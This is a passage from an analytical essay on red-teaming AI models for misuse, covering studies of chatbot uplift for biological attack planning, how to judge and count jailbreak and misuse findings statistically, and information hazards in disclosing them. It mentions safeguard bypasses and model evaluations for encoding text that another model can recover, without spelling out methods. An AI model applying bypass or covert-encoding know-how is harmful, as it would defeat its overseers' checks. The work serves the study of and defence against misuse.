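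The comparison with bug bounties is closest for bypasses, because the developer can usually reproduce a bypass and see at once that it works, as with a software bug. A new misuse route may depend on events outside the software, so the tester can't easily tell whether she has found one. The developer may also have nothing to patch. In a bug bounty, fixing the easy flaws forces later entrants to look for harder ones, but testers may keep reporting the same misuse route for years if the developer can't close it.

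### RAND's planning teams

Neither contests nor bounties compare specialists with newcomers at finding ways to misuse AI. RAND made a small attempt at this comparison in 2023, in a study of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested two language models from the summer of 2023, so its results are weak evidence about current systems, but the makeup of its teams is still of interest.

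Twelve mixed teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four scenarios, which fixed the attacker's aims, target and resources. Each team was meant to include a strategist, at least one person with relevant experience in biology and one with experience of language models. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A in the report, and one had the internet and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person.

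Mouton and colleagues then added three less balanced teams to the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The other knew language models very well, including how to get round their safeguards, but had no biological or operational experience. All three had access to a model.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, judged the plans of the mixed and operational teams on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), which gives uneven plans a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, the mixed team with LLM A in the third scenario scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

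| Team in the third scenario | Model | Viability score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | None | 3.57 |
| Mixed | LLM A | 2.37 |
| Mixed | LLM B | 3.24 |
| Operational experience only | LLM A | 2.12 |
| Operational experience only | LLM B | 1.25 |
| AI experience only | LLM B | 5.24 |

Across all four scenarios, the mixed teams averaged 3.52 without an AI model and 3.30 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. The operational teams ranked last and third from last of the 15 teams, and the team with expertise only in AI ranked first.

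In this last result, three people with no background in biology outscored every team that included someone who had one, but their score isn't fully comparable with the others. They started and finished later, so only four experts judged their plan, and the judges didn't formally discuss it. That discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. A drop of 0.50 would have left this plan at 4.74, behind the 5.11 of a mixed team in the second scenario. The team's skill with language models doesn't explain its score. According to Mouton and colleagues, the biological part of the plan was good mainly because the team read the scientific literature diligently, and the team didn't rely on the model for its central tactics.

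Each combination of scenario, experience and model had only one team, which is far too few to draw conclusions about types of people. The four mixed teams with LLM A had the same intended make-up and the same tool, yet their scores ranged from 2.37 to 5.11. Some of that spread comes from differences between scenarios, but the spread is twice the gap between the average mixed team and the average operational team in the third scenario (3.06 against 1.69). The ranking might well have been reversed with different individuals. Both operational teams also had a model, so their results don't show how they would have done without one.

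A more basic problem for discovery is that the judges scored whether a plan would work, not whether it was new. A plan that every biosecurity official already feared could have earned a nine, while an original idea with a mistake in the biology would have scored badly, even though a developer might have learned more from it. Mouton and colleagues do call one mixed team's operational design innovative, but they did not measure innovation. They also report that one team used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario, and they link this to its relatively poor score, although an organiser that hires people to find what it overlooked should want them to dispute the premise.

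Mouton and colleagues recommend using more teams and making their skills more alike, to reduce the variation that hid any effect of AI. This is good advice for measuring a model, but an organiser looking for new routes to misuse needs teams with more varied skills, because a team that differs from the others is the most likely to find something different. Mouton and colleagues themselves argue that real attacks often differ from predicted ones and that a red team should be diverse because attackers are.

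People have also drawn conclusions about AI from this study that results from 12 teams could not support. Walsh (2024), discussing the study's limitations in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor. The following year, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

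### Following a route that others know

Several better-known studies of novices test whether someone without training can follow a route that specialists already know, with or without a chatbot. This is important for judging how dangerous a known route is, but a novice can succeed without discovering anything new.

In 2023 a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour asking chatbots for help with causing a pandemic. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe three groups of three or four people, none of whom had graduate training in science. They conclude that chatbots will make weapons capable of causing a pandemic much more accessible to people with little or no laboratory training. But the groups did not find a new route. Soice and colleagues write that the chatbots directed them to the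 same published methods an expert would have identified, and to viruses that experts already considered among the most threatening.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence is weak. It describes a classroom exercise with no detailed records and no comparison group limited to a search engine. The students had no scientific training, but they had heard experts talk about biological risks beforehand.

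The exercise gives some reason to doubt that newcomers who use chatbots will think independently. The three groups worked separately, but the chatbots pointed all three to the same two viruses. Two other viruses came up in only one group each. A chatbot's knowledge comes largely from what specialists have written, so newcomers who ask it for ideas may pick up the specialists' assumptions. Forty newcomers using the same model could produce little more variety than one well-read newcomer. This is only a guess from three groups, but an organiser could test it by having half of the newcomers write down their ideas before they use the model.

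People new to a kind of harm may already have advanced training in a related field, as an older experiment shows. In May 1964 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began paying three physicists to design one using only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. The physicists had just received their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They finished in April 1967, after three person-years of work. A heavily redacted summary of the project, which became known as the Nth Country Experiment, indicates that the laboratory's experts thought the design was credible.

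The laboratory wanted to know how easily another country could get the bomb, and its newcomers suited that purpose because a government with nuclear ambitions would also have had bright physicists and no weapons designers. But the physicists knew that such weapons existed and worked, so they were largely following a known route. Their success was a rediscovery and could not have warned the laboratory about a threat it had never imagined. They also had three doctorates in physics between them, which makes their success hard to attribute to naïveté.

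*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of novices with AI, which took place in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five laboratory tasks, three of them core, that together modelled how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, so there was no sign that AI helped people finish them.

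AI may have helped participants get further. Those with AI had higher completion rates than those without at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks gave an estimated improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. AI models have improved since then.

The organisers gave participants the goal of each task without a method, so participants had to find one themselves. But they were looking for methods that trained biologists already know. The organisers had also fixed in advance what counted as success, so nobody could have scored a point by finding an easier way to do harm without a virus.

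These success rates therefore don't belong in the calculation about the forty parents. Nine of the 153 participants, or about 6%, completed the core tasks. Among 40 people like them, there would be a 91% chance that at least one would finish. That would alarm a developer who had assumed that beginners always fail. But it can't be used to estimate the chance that one of the forty would think of a route that isn't in the literature, which could be a thousand times smaller.

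The same goes for studies in which novices do well. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This is a much bigger benefit than Hong and colleagues found at the laboratory bench, where knowing the right answer is only part of the work. But researchers can measure accuracy only if they already have the right answers, so a test like this can show that novices have caught up with specialists, not that they have found something specialists missed.

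Studies like these give developers a good reason to recruit newcomers as test subjects. OpenAI's specialists had to imagine how a novice would behave, but Hong and colleagues watched real novices, and some of what they saw would have been hard to guess. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A developer that wants to know whether beginners can follow a route to misuse should ask beginners to try a safe version of it, but somebody else has to find the route first.

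### Specialists who had never asked

Specialists can also miss a misuse route because they have never looked for one. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, who used AI to design drugs, admitted in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that they had not considered how someone might misuse their software until a conference invited them to. They then concluded that the danger was serious.

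Of the cases here, this one comes closest to finding a new route to misuse. The people who found it were experts in the relevant technology but new to the idea of doing harm with it, and the outsiders' contribution was to ask them a question. How new the route was depends on whose knowledge counts, since the conference's organisers presumably suspected something similar when they invited a drug company to speak about misuse.

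The case weakens the argument from shared assumptions a little. Urbina and his colleagues all assumed their work was about curing people, but an invitation to consider misuse was enough to get them past that, without bringing in people who knew less chemistry. Where specialists' blind spots are of this sort, a developer can get much of the benefit of an outsider by having its own experts spend a week trying to misuse the model, which is roughly what red teams originally did.

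### Whom to invite

The evidence from other fields favours people highly skilled in a related field over complete novices. InnoCentive's winners mostly fit that description, as do the physicists at Livermore and the researchers who move from one bug bounty to the next. Urbina's case suggests that some specialists also need only be prompted to think about misuse. For misuse that requires technical knowledge, a developer with a fixed budget should probably spend it on specialists from several different fields, and have them work separately before they compare notes.

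The case for using complete newcomers is still stronger for fraud, harassment and other harms that need little technical knowledge, but none of these studies tested it. Most of the evidence comes from biology because governments and developers worry most about biological weapons, and biology is probably where an untrained person's fresh idea is least likely to work.

Knowing a newcomer's chance of finding a valid route that specialists have missed, the number used in the parents' example, would settle much of this, and it would not be very hard to estimate. If 300 newcomers searched independently with an open-ended brief and none of them found such a route, a developer could be 95% confident that the average chance was below about 1%. The 495 people who took part at DEF CON in 2024 also had an open-ended brief and produced no clear example of a new misuse route. However, many of them were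 experienced hackers, they had only two days, and the organisers were paying them to find flaws in a model's documentation. Without those differences, their result would put the chance below 0.6%, under the break-even point for the forty parents. A trial would need people without a hacking background, more time, and a prize for new ways to do harm. It would also need a group of specialists with the same model and the same number of hours, since a low success rate among newcomers means little if the specialists find nothing either.

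## Judging whether a finding is new and how much remains unfound

In a trial like that, as in every red-teaming exercise, someone would have to decide whether each report described a workable misuse route and whether anyone already knew of it. Suppose one of the forty parents reports that the school's homework assistant will write rough drafts of an essay a pupil has bought, so that he can pass it off as his own. The school has to decide what, if anything, to do about it.

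### Checking that the report is real

Staff first try to reproduce the result. The parent's transcript shows that the assistant did this once, but a language model can answer the same request differently each time. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's own testing, warns that a red team with one harmful answer may not know how likely the prompt is to produce another. To test an image generator for gender bias, the Microsoft team sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. At DEF CON in 2024, the researcher who won the prize for best single submission first sent the judges eight prompts, and they asked for 20 different ones, according to his account for CSET.

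Reproducing thousands of reports takes software, which makes its own mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated scorer that reported many successful bypasses, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. According to the paper, common scorers of this type catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 3% of attempts really succeed, as in Gray Swan's contest, only about 8% of the answers such a scorer flags would be real successes (0.03 × 0.9 ÷ (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.3)). Scoring the same answers again would repeat the mistakes, so somebody has to read them.

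Staff then look for duplicates. Another parent may have reported that the assistant invents laboratory notes for a copied science project. The school could count this as a different route, or as the same one because both pupils fake evidence of work. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents find flaws in mobile apps, counts several reports of one underlying issue as a single finding. Misuse routes are harder to match because they lack the location in code that software flaws usually have. A reasonable rule is to treat two reports as the same route if the same countermeasure would stop both. The school should also record the duplicates, which it will need to estimate how many routes remain unfound.

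### New to whom?

A way of misusing a model can be new to the developer, to the published literature or to attackers. The developer can check whether it already knew of the method by searching its own records. Anthropic, for example, has offered up to $35,000 for each "novel, universal jailbreak" of its classifiers. It judges the submissions by its own criteria, so "novel" presumably means new to Anthropic.

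Checking the literature is harder but possible. *MobileCybench* calls a flaw "previously unreported" if it was absent from the public record and the researchers had not reported it before. They found 23 such flaws, not counting one in an Android app that already had a public entry. Software security has public databases for checking whether a flaw is already known, and McGregor and colleagues want something similar for flaws in AI models.

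Even a complete search of the literature would miss much of what red teamers know. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 bypasses collected from Anthropic's bounty, the British and American government institutes, and academic papers. Most came from experienced red teamers. A newcomer who found one of the unpublished bypasses could honestly call it new, even though the model's defenders had already seen it.

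Software can also compare findings with the literature. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* (2025) scores each finding's novelty by its distance from known starting prompts and public attack patterns. A score like this can sort thousands of reports, but it probably favours strange wording. The parent's discovery might get a low score because the pupil's requests are all ordinary and in plain English.

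The risk depends most on whether attackers already know a route, which a developer can rarely check. A swindler with a profitable method has no reason to publish it. The developer can search its logs for signs that somebody has used the route, and a clear match would show that it isn't new to attackers. But finding no match proves little, because the swindler may use another company's model or run one on his own computer, and his requests may look just like an honest person's. Developers should therefore describe a finding with no match as new to them, or unpublished, and judge separately how likely attackers are to rediscover it.

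### What the model adds, and how much it matters

The school next asks what the pupil could have done without the assistant. He could have paid the essay's seller for drafts, or written some himself by working backwards from the finished essay. The assistant saves him money and perhaps an evening's work, a real but not large difference.

A developer can measure how much an AI model would help people cause grave harm by running an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections against misuse for weapons, includes an appendix with preliminary results from a trial in which the researchers used a recently discovered bypass. This is the right comparison for a serious finding, but nobody could run a trial for each of 200 reports, so an expert usually has to guess.

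Severity is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that there was no agreed framework for describing how severe a bypass is, and proposed one for discussion. Agreement may be hard to reach. In tests of *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, independent reviews mostly agreed on whether the target model had failed, but their risk scores were less stable. Severity also depends on what people use the model for. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same language model could help with creative writing or summarise patients' records, and that mistakes with the records would be far more dangerous.

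Last, staff look for a rule that covers the finding. At OpenAI, they consult documents such as its usage policies and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Ahmad and colleagues note that a single reply doesn't always show whether a model is following a policy, because the company enforces some policies by monitoring use and acting against accounts. The school might do something similar by forbidding faked drafts and questioning pupils about their essays. Majumdar and colleagues add that an organisation should track each finding and check that the fix causes no new problems, as a ban on all help with drafts would.

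### Where judging goes wrong

A finding may fit none of the judges' categories. *AgentXploit* (2026), which describes an automated system for attacking AI agents, reports eight vulnerabilities that matched none of the attack paths the benchmark scored. They earned the system no points, and the paper lists them separately because a score based on known targets can leave out other valid findings. A red team's judges can miss unexpected routes to misuse in the same way unless someone is assigned to read the findings that don't fit.

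Judges may also lack the knowledge to recognise a good report. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they have relied on specialists. The DEF CON panel had legal experts available, but for other questions, such as whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous substance, its members relied on their tools and on what they had studied besides computing. McGregor and colleagues advise companies that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This advice makes sense for legal questions, where the person harmed is usually an honest user, but it does less to stop misuse. A swindler will ignore the prohibition and may get round the refusal, and the company still won't have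 anyone who can judge how much harm he could do.

Even expert judges can struggle to tell whether a finding is new when earlier findings are secret. Judges at other companies can't check a report against the findings of OpenAI's private biology bounty, so two developers could each pay for the same discovery and call it new. It is equally hard to tell how many of the 139 findings at CAMLIS were new to anyone who wasn't there. A developer that rejects a tester's report as a duplicate may also be unwilling to show the tester the original.

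### Turning findings into tests

A developer can turn an accepted finding into an automated test and run it on every later model. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3. Staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red teamers' own. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model passing requests to DALL-E 3 either refused the forbidden ones or rewrote them sufficiently.

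Sometimes a finding leads to a test of something broader. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then built evaluations of whether the model could encrypt or compress text so that another model could recover it. These tests can show whether a later model has the same ability, but not what unrelated abilities it has acquired.

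This limits every test made from past findings. Repeating a test takes little effort and will catch an old problem that returns after an update. But safety benchmarks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues put it, "measure preexisting notions of harm". Generating more prompts doesn't help much, because they are variations on the same idea. For example, a school that tested 10,000 requests for essays would not learn about false drafts. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates how rare successful bypasses are, uses a public collection of about 200 distinct behaviours. The researchers added variants to bring it to about 2,000, but still considered it too limited to represent the range of behaviour in real use.

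Passing such tests is weak evidence even about known harms if the model rarely produces them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a set of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts or once in 200. After the clean result, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44%. By contrast, one reproduced failure is strong evidence that the model can produce the harmful output, although it doesn't show how often.

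### The chance that the next report is new

A developer that has judged all its reports knows which routes testers found, but not how many they missed. Biologists have the same problem when they count species. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how the statisticians Efron and Thisted treated each word in Shakespeare's writings as a species and concluded that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same approach to software, with testers in place of naturalists.

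In a hypothetical exercise, a red team submits 200 valid reports describing 40 distinct misuse routes. Testers report 18 of the routes once and nine twice. The other 13 account for the remaining 164 reports.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new route is the number of routes seen once divided by the number of reports, here 18/200, or 9%. Any of the 200 reports, had it arrived last, would have been new only if no other report described the same route, which is true of 18 of them. If the next report comes from the same sort of search, it should have about the same chance of being new.

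In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) show that this estimate is slightly too high on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common flaws and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%. They recommend it to software companies as a cautious upper bound, but in that simulation it was at least as high as the true chance only 53% of the time. With the red team's 200 reports, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 3% to 15%, so the developer shouldn't treat 9% as a ceiling.

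The estimate also depends on who is searching. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas contrast users with a fuzzer, a program that feeds many generated inputs to software. The same formula gives a separate chance of hitting a new flaw for each. For a red team, it gives the chance that the next tester's report will be new. An attacker with a different education and aim may be much more likely to think of something that isn't among the 40.

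### How many routes remain

The Chao estimate, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) traces to a 1984 paper, gives a minimum for the total number of routes. It adds to the routes already found the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice:

40 + 18² ÷ (2 × 9) = 58

At least 18 routes therefore remain unfound. If testers report equally obscure routes an average of once each, chance will leave some unreported and make others appear several times. The number unreported will be about the same as the number reported exactly once, and about twice the number reported twice. The red team saw 18 routes once and nine twice, which fits this pattern, so about 18 should have gone unreported.

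The total is a minimum because the unseen routes may be much more obscure than the ones seen once or twice. Suppose there are another 1,000 routes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in any report. In 200 reports, testers would expect to find 0.2 of them, so neither estimate would reveal that they exist. Those routes could matter most for catastrophic misuse.

With two teams, a developer can estimate how many routes remain unfound by using capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 30 routes and the other finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The second team has then found 40% of the first team's routes. If it also found 40% of all routes, the total is 50 (30 × 20 ÷ 12). Together the teams have found 38, so 12 remain unfound. If the first team is the developer's own staff, the comparison also shows what the outsiders added, in this case eight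 routes.

### How red-teaming breaks the assumptions

The estimate assumes that the two teams search independently and that all routes are about equally easy to find. Shared training violates both assumptions. Suppose there are 100 routes and a popular course for red teamers covers 40 of them. If both teams search only those 40 and find 30 and 20, they would have about 15 in common by chance. The estimate would then be about 40, which matches the number of routes the course covers but misses the other 60. A shared brief can cause the same underestimate. Separate briefs can cause an overestimate. If one team looks for fraud and the other for harassment, and they again find 30 and 20 routes but have only two in common, the estimate rises to 300.

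Even without a brief, testers favour some methods heavily. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports that a single family of approaches accounted for 51% of conversations in one human red-teaming challenge. Uneven popularity alone doesn't invalidate the Good–Turing estimate, but the estimate assumes that reports are independent draws from the same source. Testers break that assumption when they copy one another or change direction after learning what works. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an automated attacker's attempts at each harmful behaviour became 37% to 39% less varied as its success rate rose, although the decline was smaller after the researchers allowed for prompt length. A low estimated chance of new findings late in such a search may only mean that the searcher has stopped trying new approaches.

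Bounties distort how often the same finding is reported. When only the first success earns the top prize, as in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, someone who knows that a rival has already won has little reason to report the same bypass. If only the first finder reports each route, even obvious routes appear just once. Paying for each example, as the DEF CON panel briefly did for bypasses in 2024, inflates the number of repeats, because one tester can submit the same trick a hundred times and those reports can be mistaken for independent discoveries.

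The table applies these problems to the invented red team.

| What changes | Chance that the next report is new | Estimated minimum number of routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 58 |
| Judges split ten reports of popular routes into ten separate routes | 14% | 94 |
| One tester sends 100 more copies of a popular route | 6% | 58 |
| Only the first finder of each route reports it | 100% | None, because the formula divides by zero |

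The second row is the most worrying, because reasonable judges could easily disagree about ten reports out of 200. An organiser should have two people sort the reports separately and publish both sets of estimates. The organiser should also count each tester at most once per route and pay something for duplicates submitted in good faith.

A second search that differs as much as possible from the first would also help show how much remains unfound. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which uses language models to list the criteria behind people's preferences, treats the Good–Turing estimate as applying only to the final round of its search. As a check, the researchers had a second model, which behaves differently from the first, search for criteria. If the second search mostly finds the same things as the first, there is probably not much left to find. A developer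 could do the same with, say, a team of security researchers and a team of fraud investigators, provided that neither sees the other's results.

### Nobody seems to have tried this

No AI developer or contest organiser appears to have published a Good–Turing, Chao or capture–recapture estimate for its red team's findings, and the closest work measures something else. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the chance that testers will have found a bypass against the number of strategies they have tried. This curve shows whether trying more strategies still raises that chance, but not how many routes nobody has found. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a method for counting unseen species to estimate how much language models know. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested their bound only on simulated data, because real archives of software flaws record that somebody reported a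 flaw, not how many people encountered it.

Gray Swan could probably make the first estimate from its contest data, because the organisers have already grouped some of the successful attacks into families. They could count how many contestants found each family and how many families only one person found, then use those counts to estimate how many bypasses remain for the contest's own scenarios. To estimate how many unlisted misuse routes remain, an organiser would first need an open-ended exercise in which participants find enough routes for some to turn up twice.

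## When discovery is worth the risk of teaching attackers

An open-ended exercise that turned up many misuse routes would also leave dozens of people knowing about them. BlueDot Impact's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, which advises people on the organisation's biosecurity course, warns that detailed red-team findings can give attackers a list of gaps to exploit if they spread too widely. OpenAI has a similar worry about its own exercises, and Ahmad and colleagues count information hazards among the risks of red-teaming because exposing a little-known bypass can speed up misuse. Whether a search is worth this risk depends mainly on what attackers would have found without it and whether defenders can act on the result.

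### What attackers can learn

The usual classification comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several ways that spreading true information can do harm. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Even showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to a powerful idea that is already public.

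In the essay *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish distinguish ideas from implementation details. Someone may know that a kind of attack exists but be unable to carry it out until a paper supplies the method.

The school's tests of its homework assistant could produce all of these. The idea is that a pupil can fake rough drafts of a bought essay. The method is the series of requests that produces convincing drafts, and the data is a list of the phrases that the school's plagiarism software looks for. If the headmaster then gives a speech warning about bought essays, he tells the pupils nothing they couldn't have found online, but he will prompt some of them to look up the price.

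Attention matters because an attacker has to work out which of countless ways to do harm suits his purpose. Bostrom points out that defenders can do much of this work for him. The better they identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. This is a problem for red teams, whose job is to produce such a shortlist. Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea, because an enemy who notices that someone is hiding it may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

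A bypass loses its value when the developer fixes the weakness or replaces the model, but a new misuse route may work with any sufficiently capable model, including one that somebody runs at home. New misuse routes are therefore likely to stay dangerous longer, and they are also the hardest findings to get from outside testers.

### The al-Qaeda email

A favourite example of an attention hazard is an email of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, a surgeon who later led al-Qaeda, to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee. Zawahiri, who had been reading a book about biological weapons, told Atif how dangerous they were. He admitted that al-Qaeda had taken notice of them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. The next month the two men began a chemical and biological weapons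 programme, code-named "Yogurt", on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found the email on one of two computers he bought in Kabul from a seller who claimed they came from Atif's office. The text appears in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

Zawahiri may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the US defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

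Writers on information hazards tend to draw more from this email than it contains. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. But al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction and had set up a committee for them in the early 1990s. Its members tried to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million in late 1993 or early 1994, according to Terrorism Monitor's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*. Former CIA director George Tenet traced al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's work on them to a "longstanding ambition".

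American warnings may still have turned a group that was already seeking mass-casualty weapons towards biological ones. Terrorism Monitor dates the biological programme to about 1999, which is consistent with this. The email is therefore fairly good evidence that warnings influenced which weapon al-Qaeda pursued, but poor evidence that they made it want to kill large numbers of people. It is also the account of one man, a surgeon who had presumably already heard of anthrax. He was recommending the project and may have exaggerated the enemy's fears to make it sound better.

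The programme failed. A Pakistani microbiologist whom al-Qaeda recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and al-Qaeda had to abandon his laboratory in Kandahar after the American-led intervention of October 2001. The warning that such weapons were simple to make had been wrong, at least for al-Qaeda. Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons whose work features in the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006), argued that people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk of bioterrorism for a decade. If so, part of what reached Zawahiri was untrue and therefore not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. A developer that overstates how much its model could help a terrorist runs the same risk of attracting one.

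### Who gains from a finding

Lewis and colleagues make three recommendations to biologists. Before starting work, researchers should anticipate whether it will produce hazardous information. They should consider how much that information would help both good and bad actors. If they disclose it, they should do so in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

Red teams have particular reason to follow the advice about timing. If an organiser first thinks about secrecy after a tester has found something alarming, a dozen people may already know about it, and a public quarrel over what to do will advertise the finding. This happened in 2011, when two groups of virologists modified bird flu in ways that suggested it could spread between people. An American advisory board recommended against publication only after the work was complete and one of the virologists had presented his results at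 a conference. Meetings between governments and a moratorium on such research followed, and the argument about publication is still largely unresolved.

Lewis and colleagues suggest predicting how hazardous information will be by asking how much it adds to what is already widely available. If an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to reveal. Information is also more dangerous if it can replace something attackers lack, and it may become more dangerous later if a difficult technique becomes cheap. Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to be cautious when they are unsure, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

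AI models complicate these judgements by changing which piece an attacker is missing. Most people can't use an idea if they lack the skill to carry it out, but once a chatbot supplies the skill, the idea could become the hardest piece to find. A red team testing a model is well placed to notice this because it can see which other pieces the model provides. It also shouldn't assume that an idea is safe just because specialists have known about it for years without anyone using it.

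Weighing the benefits to attackers and defenders is difficult even in hindsight. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that their modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated animals. Critics feared that someone would use the same method to make a smallpox virus that vaccines couldn't stop. Others thought publication was useful because it showed that vaccines alone were not enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

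Secrecy did some harm in 2013, when researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from terrorists, but this also meant few other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. A developer could make the same mistake by showing a tester's frightening report to only three employees, none of whom knows enough to see that the method it describes would fail.

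### Would attackers find it anyway?

One reason to search for new misuse routes is that attackers are searching too. If they are going to find a route anyway, defenders gain time by finding it first. *Anonymous answers* is a set of interviews with eleven biosecurity experts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In it, Expert 3 argues that people independently rediscover ideas all the time and that serious threats will emerge whether or not anyone discusses them. Expert 9 says that an adversary who can exploit new biotechnology can probably read the scientific literature, and that somebody without the skill would struggle to use a new idea.

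In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a guide for newcomers that others adapted for a course, Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that someone will probably reveal a dangerous idea eventually, but argue that this may take a long time and that the delay is valuable. Their example is natural selection, which Darwin thought of about 20 years before Wallace did, although it seemed obvious once people had heard it. The example also gives a little support to the view that someone else will find the idea anyway, because Wallace eventually did.

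To show the value of delay, they imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and that will become common knowledge in ten years. If everyone learned about it today, the world would be exposed to it for 30 years instead of 20, or 50% longer. They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That is correct only if 5% is the probability that this design causes a catastrophe. If 5% is instead the design's share of a total risk of, say, 4%, the addition is 0.1 percentage points (4% × 5% × 50%), which is still a great deal of harm from one careless disclosure.

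How likely attackers are to find a route by themselves also depends on how many are looking. Crawford and colleagues suspect that biosecurity researchers outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated or more creative, in which case defenders will think of most of the dangerous ideas. That sounds right for biology, but the reverse is probably true of fraud, because swindlers make a living from new tricks and must far outnumber the people who red-team chatbots for fraud. If a tester thinks of a new way to cheat pensioners, a criminal may well be using it already.

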